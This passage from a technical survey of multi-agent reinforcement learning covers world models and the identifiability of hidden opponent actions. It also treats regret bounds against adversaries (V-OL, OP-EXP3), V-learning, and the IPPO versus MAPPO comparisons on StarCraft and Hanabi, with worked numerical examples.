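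Finally, a strong opponent can deliberately exploit the learner's ignorance. Suppose it plays Rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each. In the game with doubled payoffs, Paper then earns the learner an average of 0.8 per round, and the other moves lose 0.2. Once the learner has settled on Paper, the opponent switches to playing Scissors 60% of the time, and Paper loses an average of 0.8 per round. Holeček and Lisý did not test their models against an opponent trained to do this. Knowing the payoff table would not have prevented the first losses after the switch, because they came from a change in the opponent's policy, but it would have helped the learner recover.

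### The experiment with doubled payoffs

Holeček and Lisý trained two versions of their world model. The centralised version received both players' actions and observations, while the decentralised version gave each player a separate model based on that player's own actions and observations. The designs were otherwise the same. Both versions trained for 1,000 steps with 10 random seeds. At each checkpoint, they ran imagined rounds alongside real ones with the same moves and compared the results.

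| Prediction | Centralised model's error | Decentralised model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the game is over | 0 within 100 steps | 0 within 100 steps |
| Which moves are legal | 0 within 100 steps | 0 within 100 steps |
| Observations | 0 after about 200 steps | 0 after about 600 steps |
| Reward | Fell to 0 | Rose to about 1.0 |

The decentralised model learned everything that did not depend on the opponent's move. Its reward predictions were worse after training than before, which Holeček and Lisý attribute to the predictions' dependence on past play.

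The test measures errors in predicting individual rewards, which no model can predict reliably without the opponent's move. When both players use this game's equilibrium strategy, playing Rock 40%, Paper 20% and Scissors 40% of the time, each move earns 0 on average. A model that knew these averages exactly would still be off by 0.96 per round, because most rounds have a winner. A model with an error of about 1.0 may therefore still have the averages right, and they are enough to choose a good move against a fixed opponent.

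### What a centralised model adds in larger games

The full algorithm, NashDreamer, trains both players of a zero-sum game. It is a CTDE method because the world model uses both players' actions and observations, but each policy uses only its own player's record. During imagined games, the algorithm draws both players' moves from their current policies, which is possible because one learner controls both sides (level 1 on the four-level scale). Training the world model alone requires only records of both players' actions and observations (level 2).

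Holeček and Lisý combined the world model with two existing methods for learning policies, RNaD and MMD, and compared the results with those of the same methods without a model. They measured NashConv, the total that the two players could gain by switching to their best replies, so lower is better.

In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players cannot see each other's marks, RNaD with the world model needed about a quarter of the real experience to match plain RNaD's final result. It also learned from fewer real games in a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, though both methods ended up at about the same level. For the two largest games, Holeček and Lisý estimated NashConv by training opponents against the finished policies:

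| Estimated NashConv after training | Without a world model | With a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel with 13 cards, RNaD | 0.356 | 0.168 |
| Goofspiel with 13 cards, MMD | 0.732 | 0.763 |
| Battleship, RNaD | 1.155 | 1.169 |
| Battleship, MMD | 1.022 | 0.817 |

The model helped one of the two methods in each game and made little difference to the other. In Leduc poker, a small card game, the model made RNaD worse under the default settings because it did not distinguish the 30 possible deals of the private cards. Other settings restored performance to roughly that of RNaD with a replay buffer. Observing both players' moves therefore removes one source of error, but the model of the game can still be inaccurate.

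Only the Rock-Paper-Scissors experiment isolates the benefit of seeing the opponent's moves, because all the other comparisons are with methods that have no world model.

### When a learner can recover the rules anyway

A proof by Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, supports the argument about entanglement. Schur gives the example of a video of a television that keeps changing channels. Either the television is broken or someone out of view is using a remote control, and a viewer cannot tell which from the video alone. The proof uses two equally likely outcomes. Two hidden actions, each chosen half the time, could determine the outcome completely, or they could only shift the odds to 75:25 in one direction or the other. The observed frequencies would be the same in both cases.

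Records of several people can resolve the ambiguity. If channels change more often when one viewer is in the room than when another is, the viewers must be doing something. Schur proves that a learner can recover both the rules and the policies, apart from the names of the actions, if it knows how many actions there are and whose behaviour each record shows. The proof also requires that the rules are the same for everyone, the actions have distinguishable effects, and the policies differ enough.

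Schur does not study games, but the same reasoning applies if the learner treats its own move as part of the situation and the reward as part of the outcome. Suppose the learner plays the matching game against opponents A and B. A copies the learner's move 70% of the time, and B copies it 20% of the time, so the learner's average reward is 0.7 against A and 0.2 against B. If rewards were purely random, the average would be the same against both, so the learner can tell that the opponents' moves matter.

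The learner still can't be sure of the rules. They might reward a match 70% of the time and a mismatch 20%, with A always copying and B never copying. With two hidden actions, Schur's condition requires each action to have at least one opponent that always chooses it. The learner also needs to know which opponent it is facing, and it doesn't get this information when a single opponent changes its policy without warning.

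A learner can also learn more about the game if it knows that the rules involve no chance. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, proves that a learner can recover hidden actions, again apart from their names, if each has a distinct effect that involves no chance. The theorem also assumes that situations vary continuously, so it does not apply directly to a game with three moves, but the same kind of knowledge helps in Rock-Paper-Scissors with doubled payoffs.

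Suppose the opponent always plays Rock 50%, Paper 30% and Scissors 20% of the time. When the learner plays Rock, it receives 0, −2 and 1 in those proportions. When it plays Paper, it receives 2, 0 and −2, and when it plays Scissors, −1, 2 and 0. The opponent chooses without seeing the learner's move, so rewards that occur equally often for different learner moves must come from the same opponent move. The learner can therefore match rewards by frequency and work out all nine payoffs without seeing the opponent's moves.

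This method fails if two of the opponent's moves are equally common, as Rock and Scissors are at equilibrium, or if the proportions keep changing. It also assumes that the game's rules involve no chance. Otherwise, the learner could explain the same rewards by random rules. "Mathematical necessity" is therefore right for a learner that faces one opponent and knows nothing else about the game, but too strong as a general statement.

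### Modelling the game and the opponent together

A decentralised learner can always learn what Holeček and Lisý call a "joint-system model", which describes how the world behaves against a particular opponent. This model may be all the learner needs. If the opponent in the matching game keeps copying 70% of the time, every move is worth 0.7, whichever explanation is true. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states more generally that two models are equivalent for planning if they produce the same value updates for the policies and value functions in use.

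Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) prove in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* that when the other agents' policies are fixed, a smaller model can be enough to compute an exact best response, provided it correctly summarises how those agents affect the learner's part of the problem. For instance, a waiter may need to know how long the cook will take but not how the cook prepares the food. Their method derives this summary from a complete model of the game, so the proof does not show that a learner could find it from its own records.

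The opponent can change its behaviour between games, as long as it does so predictably. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proposes LILI, a method for playing against opponents that change strategy between games. An encoder condenses the learner's own states, actions and rewards from the last game into a description of the opponent's next strategy. A decoder uses this description to predict the states and rewards of the next game, which trains both networks without any record of the opponent's strategy.

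In one test, two robot arms played air hockey, and the opponent aimed away from wherever the learner had last blocked. The learner picked up this pattern and used it to steer the opponent towards shots that were easier to block. It did not need to separate the rules of air hockey from the opponent's habits. *RILI* (2022) extends the approach to a series of different partners by using the last several games instead of just the last one.

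A designer can also build a joint model that covers many possible opponents. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* describes the same ambiguity as Holeček and Lisý and proposes a method, CASTLE, to work around it. Before the agents start learning separately, the designer restarts a simulator from recorded situations and tries each of an agent's possible actions while the other agents follow policies from a stored population. The model learns the average consequences of these actions, then stays fixed while each agent learns from its own experience.

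In three tasks with moving agents, CASTLE scored 10.67, 6.46 and 0.33 normalised points above the best decentralised alternative. But only the later stage of its training is decentralised, because the designer first needs a simulator and policies for the other agents. The model's predictions depend on how well those policies represent the opponents the agent will meet.

### Why the rules matter when opponents adapt

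The best argument for learning the rules separately is that they stay valid when the opponent changes. When the opponent switches from Rock to Scissors, all three average payoffs in a joint model become wrong, and the learner has to try each of its moves again, learning about only one per round. If it knew the payoff table and could see the opponent's moves, it could work out after every round what all three of its moves would have earned.

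LILI avoids this problem only if the opponent changes in a way LILI can predict. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold when the other agents use reinforcement learning. An opponent trying to exploit the learner has an incentive to break any pattern the learner has found.

The table also allows the learner to protect itself without predicting the opponent at all. By playing Rock 40%, Paper 20% and Scissors 40% of the time, it earns 0 on average against any opponent, however that opponent adapts. The averages in a joint model are not enough to find this strategy. Against an opponent that already plays it, all three averages are 0, exactly as they would be in a game that never paid anything. (A learner can also approach such a strategy through repeated play without a model of the game.)

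An agent can do well against particular opponents and still lack this protection. In 13-card Goofspiel, RNaD with the world model won 49.7% of its matches against plain RNaD, so the two appeared equally strong. But Holeček and Lisý estimated that opponents trained to beat each version could gain less than half as much against the one with the model.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the learner can compute the safe strategy from the nine payoffs alone. If it sees the opponent's moves, it can learn those payoffs within a few dozen rounds, even if the opponent's policy stays hidden.

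## Learning against an adversary: the cost of hidden actions and hidden policies

A learner that never sees its opponent's moves may be unable to learn the rules of a game, but it can still improve by playing repeatedly. How much it can improve depends on the opponent. The theorems below assume the worst case, in which the opponent may know the rules and the learner's algorithm and can choose a new policy each time they play.

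The learner plays $K$ games of $H$ steps each, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. Let $V(\pi, \nu)$ be its expected total reward in one game when it uses policy $\pi$ and the opponent uses policy $\nu$. Researchers measure regret against two benchmarks. Hindsight regret, which most papers call external regret, compares the learner with the best single policy it could have used in all $K$ games:

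$$R_{\text{hindsight}} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[V(\pi, \nu_k) - V(\pi_k, \nu_k)\right].$$

Value regret compares it with the minimax value, the most that a player can guarantee itself against any opponent:

$$R_{\text{value}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[V^* - V(\pi_k, \nu_k)\right], \qquad V^* = \max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} V(\pi, \nu).$$

Value regret measures whether a learner is safe, while hindsight regret also measures whether it exploits a weak opponent. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, illustrate the difference with Rock-Paper-Scissors. Suppose the opponent plays Rock for 500,000 games and then Paper for another 500,000. A learner that plays each move a third of the time secures the minimax value of 0, so it has no value regret. Its hindsight regret is 500,000, because always playing Paper would have won 500,000 games and drawn the rest.

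If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average regret per game shrinks towards zero. In one-step games such as this one, standard algorithms keep even hindsight regret to the order of $\sqrt{K}$ without seeing the opponent's moves. Longer games are harder because the opponent also influences which situations the learner reaches.

### Three information settings

In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied learners that see neither their opponent's actions nor its policy. Liu, Wang and Jin studied learners that see the actions, and learners that also receive the opponent's policy after each game. The table gives the order of the regret, with numbers for $H = 20$ and $K = 1{,}000{,}000$. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and step.

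| What the learner sees of its opponent | Hindsight regret | Value regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At least $\min\{\sqrt{2^H K}, K\}$: 1,000,000 | At most $K^{2/3}$ with a fast algorithm: 10,000; at most $\sqrt{K}$ with a very slow one: 1,000 |
| Its actions | At least $\min\{2^H, K\}$: 1,000,000 | At most $\sqrt{K}$: 1,000 |
| Its actions, and its policy after each game | At most $\sqrt{K}$ compared with Markov policies: 1,000 | At most $\sqrt{K}$: 1,000 |

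The figures leave out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the number of steps, states and actions, so they show how fast regret grows but not how much a learner would lose.

The three rows are close to levels 4, 3 and 1 on the four-level scale, the last with a delay of one game. Both players always see the full state, so the upper bounds do not cover two firms with private books. The lower bounds still apply to such firms, because a game with a public state is a special case of a game with private information.

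### A lock that gives no feedback

Tian and colleagues prove the lower bound for hidden actions with a game that works like a combination lock. At each step, the state is 0 or 1, and the learner picks action 0 or 1. A secret combination determines, for each step, whether the correct action is the same number as the state or the other number. The learner stays on a good path until its first mistake, which puts it on a bad path for the rest of the game. The only reward comes at the end and is more likely on the good path.

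The learner cannot tell from the states which path it is on. Before each game, the opponent randomly draws which of the two states will lie on the good path at each step, so the learner sees a random series of 0s and 1s on either path. Its only evidence is the final reward, which depends on the whole combination. A 20-step game has about a million combinations, and the learner can do no better than test them one by one. The policy that follows the correct combination does well whatever the opponent draws, so the learner's hindsight regret keeps growing while it searches.

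More memory or computing power does not help, because the information is missing from the learner's records. Shorter games are manageable. With 10 steps, the bound is about 32,000 over a million games, but with 30 steps, the learner would need about a billion games before its average loss had to fall.

The lock works only if the opponent's actions stay hidden. The opponent has four actions at each step. Two of them make the next state depend on the learner's choice, and the opponent uses these on the good path. On the bad path it uses the other two, which make the learner's choice irrelevant. A learner that saw these actions would notice a mistake one step later and could work out the combination step by step.

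### V-OL: reaching the minimax value without seeing a move

A learner with the same limited information can still approach the minimax value. Tian and colleagues' algorithm, V-OL, keeps an estimated value $V_h(s)$ for every state $s$ at every step $h$, which starts at the highest possible value, $H$. It also keeps a running loss $L_h(s, a)$ for each of the learner's own actions. At each step of each game, it does the following:

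1. It draws an action $a$ from its current policy $\pi_h(\cdot \mid s)$ and observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It adds one to the number of visits $t$ to this state, and moves the state's value towards what it has just experienced:
$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha_t)\, V_h(s) + \alpha_t \left(r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\right).$$
The step size $\alpha_t$ and the bonus $\beta_t$ both shrink as visits accumulate. The bonus keeps the estimates for rarely visited states high.
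3. It computes a loss for the action it took,
$$\ell = \frac{H - r - V_{h+1}(s')}{\pi_h(a \mid s) + \eta_t},$$
and sets the loss of every other action to 0. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for how rarely the learner tries some actions. The small number $\eta_t$ limits the size of the loss.
4. It averages these losses into $L_h(s, \cdot)$, again with step size $\alpha_t$.
5. It makes actions with lower running losses more likely, by setting $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ proportional to $\exp(-\eta_t L_h(s, a)/\alpha_t)$.

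Steps 3 to 5 are an adversarial bandit algorithm, and V-OL runs one at every state. Such an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options when an adversary may set the payoffs and the learner sees only the payoff of its own choice.

V-OL never estimates the game's rules and keeps no values for pairs of actions. A learner that kept such values, like the joint-action learners in the Climb Game, would need to see the opponent's action to know which entry to update. In V-OL, the opponent's action affects the learner's records only through the reward and the next state, which the learner sees. The size of V-OL's tables and its regret bound therefore do not depend on how many actions the opponent has. Nine opponents with five actions each have almost two million joint actions, but V-OL can treat them as a single opponent without larger tables or a weaker regret bound. The benchmark is then what the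 learner could guarantee itself if all nine worked against it.

The proof of the guarantee works backwards from the last step, where each state is a one-step game. In each of these states, the bandit algorithm does nearly as well as any fixed mix of actions would have done, including the minimax mix, which secures the state's minimax value whatever the opponent plays. Adding the bonus makes the estimate $V_H(s)$ very likely to be at least that value. The same argument applies to each earlier step, with the estimated value of the next state counted as part of the reward. The value regret is therefore at most the gap between the learner's estimates and the expected returns of the policies it plays.

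To close that gap, V-OL has to give recent games more weight. Apart from logarithms and a small extra term, its regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{G H^5 S A K} + \frac{KH}{G},$$

where $S$ is the number of states per step, $A$ is the number of the learner's actions, and a larger $G$ favours recent games more strongly. With $G = 1$, as in an earlier version designed for self-play, the second term equals the most the learner could possibly lose. Balancing the two terms gives regret of order $K^{2/3}$. In 20-step games with two states per step and two actions, the best $G$ for a million games is about 3. The thousandth visit to a state then has a weight of 6% in its estimate instead of 2%.

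In this example, the bound is about 6.3 million out of a possible 20 million, even without constants and logarithms. Tian and colleagues also analyse a Q-learning method for visible actions. Its regret grows more slowly with the number of games, as $\sqrt{K}$, but also grows with the square root of the number of opponent actions. With four opponent actions, its bound is about 7.2 million. Seeing the actions therefore improves the guarantee here only if there are more games or the opponent has fewer actions.

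### From $K^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{K}$

V-OL's bound is no better against an opponent that never changes, even though such an opponent is just part of a fixed environment. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of V-learning that adapts to how much the opponent changes. It also uses a more demanding benchmark than the minimax value, namely the value of the game when the opponent is restricted at each state to the policies it used there.

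In the Rock-Paper-Scissors example, the opponent used only Rock and Paper. A learner that plays Paper two thirds of the time and Scissors one third earns an average of 1/3 per round against either move, so the new benchmark is about 333,000, between the minimax benchmark of 0 and the hindsight benchmark of 500,000. If the opponent never changes its policy, the new benchmark equals the hindsight benchmark.

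The algorithm restarts its learning when its results are worse than they should be against an unchanging opponent. Over $K$ games, its regret is of order $\sqrt{K}$ against a fixed Markov policy, at most of order $\sqrt{LK}$ against an opponent that changes policy $L - 1$ times, and of order $K^{2/3}$ in the worst case. For a million games, ignoring constant factors, that is 1,000 against a fixed opponent, about 3,200 against one that changes policy nine times, and 10,000 in the worst case. A learner can therefore fully exploit a stable opponent without seeing its actions or policy.

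Nine months later, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, showed that one common variant of V-learning cannot achieve regret better than $K^{2/3}$ if its settings stay fixed, because its value estimates lag behind the opponent. Suppose a state gives the learner a loss of 0 in each of the first 990,000 games and 1 in each of the last 10,000. By the end, the average loss over all games is still only 0.01. The learner uses this average at earlier steps of the game, so at those steps it counts a total loss of at most 100 when the true loss is 10,000. A shorter memory reduces lag but adds noise, as it does for a predictor of the opponent's actions. If the learner remembers about $W$ games, lag adds about $W$ to its regret and noise adds about $K/\sqrt{W}$. The best compromise for a million games is $W = 10{,}000$, at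 which each adds about 10,000.

A new algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ against any opponent, even when the opponent's actions and policies are hidden. It keeps many candidate tables of values instead of one, and each candidate has its own policy for every state. The algorithm gives more weight to candidates whose predictions match what happens. Before each game, it chooses how to mix the candidates' policies at each state so that the predictions for successive steps stay consistent whatever the opponent does.

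No algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{K}$ rate, but this one is impractical because its collection can contain up to $(HK + 1)^S$ tables, where $S$ now counts the states of all steps together. In the 20-step example with 40 states, that is about $10^{292}$ tables. At this scale, its guarantee is also only slightly better than V-OL's, at about 5.1 million instead of 6.3 million, again ignoring constants and logarithms. It is not known whether a fast algorithm can reach the same rate.

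### Visible actions do not reveal a policy

A learner that sees its opponent's actions can recognise the combination lock, but an opponent can still hide another trap in its policy. Suppose the two pricing firms can see each other's prices and compete in seasons of 20 days. The rival's program prices low for 19 days, then prices high on the last day only if firm 1 has followed a secret pattern of high and low prices over those 19 days. Firm 1 learns nothing about the pattern until the last day, and there are 524,288 patterns to try. It cannot tell from the rival's past prices how the rival would respond to a pattern it has not tried, because that response is part of the rival's hidden policy.

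Liu, Wang and Jin prove a general version of this. They show that an opponent can imitate any partially observed environment. The imitation takes two steps of the game for each step of the environment:

1. Only the learner's action matters. The game moves to a state that records the current observation and this action.
2. Only the opponent's action matters. The opponent names the next observation, and the game moves there.

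The opponent remembers the whole game, so it can draw each observation with the same probability as in the environment it imitates. Seeing the opponent's action gives the learner no extra information, because that action is the next state, which the learner would have seen anyway. Learning to exploit this opponent is therefore as hard as learning in the imitated environment.

Some such environments are very hard. The proof uses one with a good and a bad hidden state, in which one of four actions at each step keeps the learner in the good state. Both states look the same until the end, when only the good state brings a reward. A 20-step game imitates ten steps of this environment, so there are roughly $4^{10}$ action sequences to try, again about a million. The opponent uses the same policy in every game, so the difficulty comes from its memory rather than from changes in its policy.

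An opponent without memory can be just as hard to learn against if it switches between policies. In a second proof, the opponent draws one of $H$ Markov policies before each game. The learner sees the opponent's actions but not which policy it drew, so the policy acts as the hidden state. The lower bound is then $\min\{2^H, K\}/H$, or about 50,000 in the example.

The November 2026 paper by Liu, Luo and colleagues states that algorithms with visible actions already achieve low external regret. This is true for value regret, but Liu, Wang and Jin's theorems show that low hindsight regret is impossible in general.

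### What changes when the opponent reveals its policy

If the learner receives the opponent's policy after each game, it can calculate how well every other policy would have done in that game. Liu, Wang and Jin's algorithm, OP-EXP3, uses this as follows:

1. It draws a policy from a list of candidates according to their current weights and plays one game with it.
2. It receives the opponent's policy and estimates what each candidate would have earned against it. The estimate uses a model of the rules learned from both players' actions, with a bonus for situations the learner has rarely seen.
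3. It raises the weights of the candidates that would have done well.

One game thus provides evidence about all the candidates, whereas a learner in the combination lock tests one combination at a time. The number of candidates affects the regret only through its logarithm. Two states per step, two actions and 20 steps give about $10^{12}$ deterministic Markov policies, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 28. Hindsight regret compared with Markov policies is then of order $\sqrt{K}$, even if the opponent's policies depend on memory.

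Exploiting an adversary remains exponentially hard when the learner sees its actions, but not, for this benchmark, when the learner also sees its policy afterwards. The hidden policy is thus a greater obstacle than the hidden actions. These results describe the worst case, and few adversaries set secret patterns for their competitors. An adversary with a stable Markov policy is easy to exploit even when everything about it is hidden.

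Some problems remain even when policies are revealed. If the benchmark includes policies with memory, regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ is possible if the opponent uses only a few different policies. With $2^H$ policies, the lower bound is again of order $\min\{2^H, K\}$. The proof uses a game with two actions, in which the learner earns 1 if its last action matches the opponent's last action. The opponent chooses all its actions at random before each game, so every learner wins half the time. However, a policy chosen in hindsight can encode which last action followed each sequence of the opponent's earlier actions. Over a million 20-step games, each sequence of 19 earlier actions occurs about twice on average, and the best such policy would win about 77% of the time. This lower bound reflects a weakness of the benchmark, since the opponent's play had no pattern for a learner to exploit.

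Computation is a more serious limit, because OP-EXP3 has to evaluate every candidate after every game, which is impossible with $10^{12}$ of them. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that no fast algorithm can keep hindsight regret growing more slowly than $K$ in general, unless problems that computer scientists believe to be hard are easy. They show that such an algorithm could also solve 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The result holds even if the learner knows the rules, sees the opponent's policy after each game and is compared only with Markov policies, and the opponent draws at random from a small, known set of Markov policies.

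Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) had already proved a related limit in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*. Computing a good response to a fixed opponent with memory can be as hard as learning parity with noise, another problem for which no fast method is known.

### When every player runs the same algorithm

The lower bounds require an opponent that has a secret and chooses its behaviour to hide it. No player does this if a designer gives them all the same learning algorithm, a point Tian and colleagues make about self-play. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022) gives a more specific reason. A player's regret grows more slowly than the number of games if the other players' policies change only gradually, and the designer can choose an algorithm that ensures this.

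Bai and colleagues first developed V-learning for two players with opposed rewards, and *V-Learning* (2021) presents it as a decentralised algorithm for several agents. During learning, each player follows much the same steps as in V-OL and uses only the public state, its own actions and its own rewards.

For two players with opposed rewards, the aim is an approximate Nash equilibrium. V-learning needs a number of games proportional to $H^6 S(A + B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two players' numbers of actions. A comparable Q-learning method that uses both players' actions needs a number proportional to $H^5 SAB$. If both players have 100 actions and the game has $H = 20$ steps, V-learning needs 60% fewer games by this measure. Ignoring the other player's actions can therefore reduce the number of games needed, because the learner does not have to try every combination of the two players' actions.

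V-learning builds the equilibrium from policies stored throughout training, not just the final ones. To play it, the players draw a past game at random and use the policies they had then, drawing again at each step from earlier visits to the same state. In games where rewards are not simply opposed, all the players have to use the same random draw. The result is then a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player can expect to gain by committing to another policy before the draw.

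Two competing firms using this method would have to coordinate their prices through shared random draws, which is a form of cooperation even though neither reveals its policy.

Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, asked whether players could do without the shared draw if each kept its regret low during learning. They proved that no fast algorithm can keep every player's regret low in general, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of computing equilibria. The proof needs only two players if they use Markov policies, and three if they may use memory. The result holds even if the rules are known and one program controls every player. It also implies that V-learning's play during training does not have low regret for every player. The 2022 result is consistent with this because it measures regret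 only against fixed Markov policies, and a player with memory can sometimes do better. If the rules are unknown, the number of games needed grows exponentially with the number of players, however much computing power is available.

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, give an algorithm that works without shared random numbers or communication. In games of $H$ steps, the players' average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, with an error of order $K^{-3/(3H+1)}$ after $K$ games. For 20-step games, this factor is still about 0.5 after a million games, and reaching 0.1 would take about $10^{20}$ games. Discounting helps because distant rewards matter less, so the players can ignore later steps. As the required accuracy increases, the number of games needed then grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an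 exponential. Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove, under a stronger assumption about the difficulty of computing equilibria, that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the discounted problem in general when the players learn independently.

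## Large benchmarks and teams of language models: what each way of training costs

Worst-case theorems have little bearing on teammates, who have no reason to hide anything from each other. A designer who builds a whole team can often train it with either kind of critic, so researchers can compare the two on the same task. The best-known comparison uses PPO, which limits how much one update can change a policy.

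### Independent and multi-agent PPO in StarCraft

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained teams of StarCraft units against the game's built-in program at its hardest setting. In their method, independent PPO (IPPO), the critic takes only a unit's own recent observations and learns from the team's reward. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a centralised critic that also receives the state of the whole battle. In both methods, each agent's policy maximises

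$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(w_i \hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_i\right)\right], \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i \mid h_i)}.$$

$\hat{A}_i$ is the estimated advantage of the action, and the clip function keeps the ratio $w_i$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an agent that picked a good action with probability 0.5 in the last batch of data gains nothing from raising that probability above 0.6 before it collects new data.

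In 2020, IPPO beat MAPPO by a wide margin on some of the hardest maps. A year later, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found almost no difference:

| Median games won, % | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
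| 27m_vs_30m | – | – | 69.5 | 93.8 |

Part of the change probably comes from the centralised critic's input. The game's own description of the state leaves out facts about the individual unit, such as which actions it can take. Yu and colleagues got poor results on harder maps when they gave the critic only this description, and better results when they added the unit's own observation. Joining all the units' observations into one long input worked badly, especially on maps with many units. A centralised critic can therefore do worse than a decentralised one because its input is badly chosen, even when it has more information.

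In the 2021 results, IPPO and MAPPO were within four percentage points of each other on 22 of 23 maps. The exception was the battle of 27 marines against 30, which had the largest team in the comparison. The number of agents also mattered in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 points and MAPPO 23.89. With five, IPPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO 23.04. The centralised critic gained useful information from a small addition to its input, the player's own hand.

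IPPO may do well where earlier independent learners often failed because it clips its policy updates. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that without clipping, IPPO performed poorly on all six maps they tested, and that lowering the learning rate did not have the same effect as clipping. They suspect that clipping makes the environment less non-stationary because each agent's teammates change their behaviour more gradually. Yu and colleagues suspect the same and found that agents did worse when they reused each batch of data too often. If they are right, an agent benefits from limits on its partners' updates, which it cannot impose on a rival.

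The StarCraft tests also fall short of strictly decentralised training, because the IPPO agents shared the parameters of their actors and critics.

### Discounting a partner's mistakes

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that StarCraft battles lack a problem found in the Climb Game, where a partner's exploration makes the best action look bad. Units in a battle may be able to coordinate in a series of easier steps instead of all at once. IPPO did have this problem in a version of Stag Hunt that penalises failed hunts.

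Hysteretic learning is a remedy that needs no information about the partner. The learner uses a step size $\alpha$ when a result is better than expected and a smaller one, $\beta$, when it is worse:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(h_i', a') - Q_i(h_i, a_i),$$

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(h_i, a_i) + \begin{cases} \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0, \\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0. \end{cases}$$

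In the Climb Game, suppose agent 1 values $u_1$ at 5, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$. It plays $u_1$ while its partner tries $u_2$, and they receive −30. The game has one step, so $\delta = -30 - 5 = -35$. An ordinary learner would lower the value to $5 - 3.5 = 1.5$, but the hysteretic learner lowers it only to $5 - 0.35 = 4.65$. If the partner had also played $u_1$, either kind of learner would have raised the value to $5 + 0.1 \times 6 = 5.6$.

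Over many rounds, this can change which action looks best. Against a partner that plays each action a third of the time, agent 1's ordinary values for $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. With small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the same ten-to-one ratio, the hysteretic values settle around 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4, so agent 1 prefers $u_1$. By the same calculation, agent 2 also prefers $u_1$. If $\alpha$ is less than seven times $\beta$, however, agent 1 still prefers $u_3$.

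Lenient learning ignores bad results mainly at the start, when partners explore most. The learner keeps a temperature $T$ for each action and lowers it every time it takes that action. It always learns from a better result, but ignores a worse one with probability $1 - e^{-kT}$, where $k$ is a constant. With $k = 1$ and a temperature of 2, it ignores the −30 with a probability of 86%. Otherwise, it lowers the value to 1.5, as an ordinary learner would. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of ignoring the −30 is 10%.

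Both methods treat a bad result as the partner's mistake, even when it is bad luck, so they overestimate the value of actions with random rewards. An action that gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability is worth 0 on average, but the hysteretic learner in the example would value it at about 8.2. Lenience fades as the temperature falls, which eventually corrects such errors, but they persist in a hysteretic learner with fixed step sizes.

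The assumption is also wrong for rivals. When firm 1's rival prices high only two days in ten, a high price earns firm 1 an average of 3.6 and a low price earns it 5.6. A hysteretic learner with the same step sizes would value the high price at about 7.7 and the low price at about 7.1, so it would choose the high price.

### Whose rewards an agent should learn from

A teammate's actions also make it hard to tell which agent earned a reward. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, study this problem in teams where each agent has its own reward and the goal is to maximise the sum. An agent can learn from its own reward alone or add the rewards of others:

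$$A_i = \sum_{j \in S_i} r_j - b_i.$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of agents whose rewards count, always including agent $i$, and $b_i$ is a baseline that does not depend on the actions. If $S_i$ leaves out an agent whose reward depends on agent $i$'s action, the policy gradient is biased because it omits that effect. Adding an agent whose reward does not depend on agent $i$'s action leaves the average gradient unchanged but generally makes individual estimates noisier.

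On this basis, Zhao and Li place independent PPO at the low-variance, high-bias end of the range. They use "independent PPO" for agents that each learn from their own reward, and "MAPPO" for agents that learn from the sum of all rewards. The two methods therefore differ in the rewards they use, not in the critic's input. The StarCraft version of independent PPO learned from the team's reward, so it does not have this bias.

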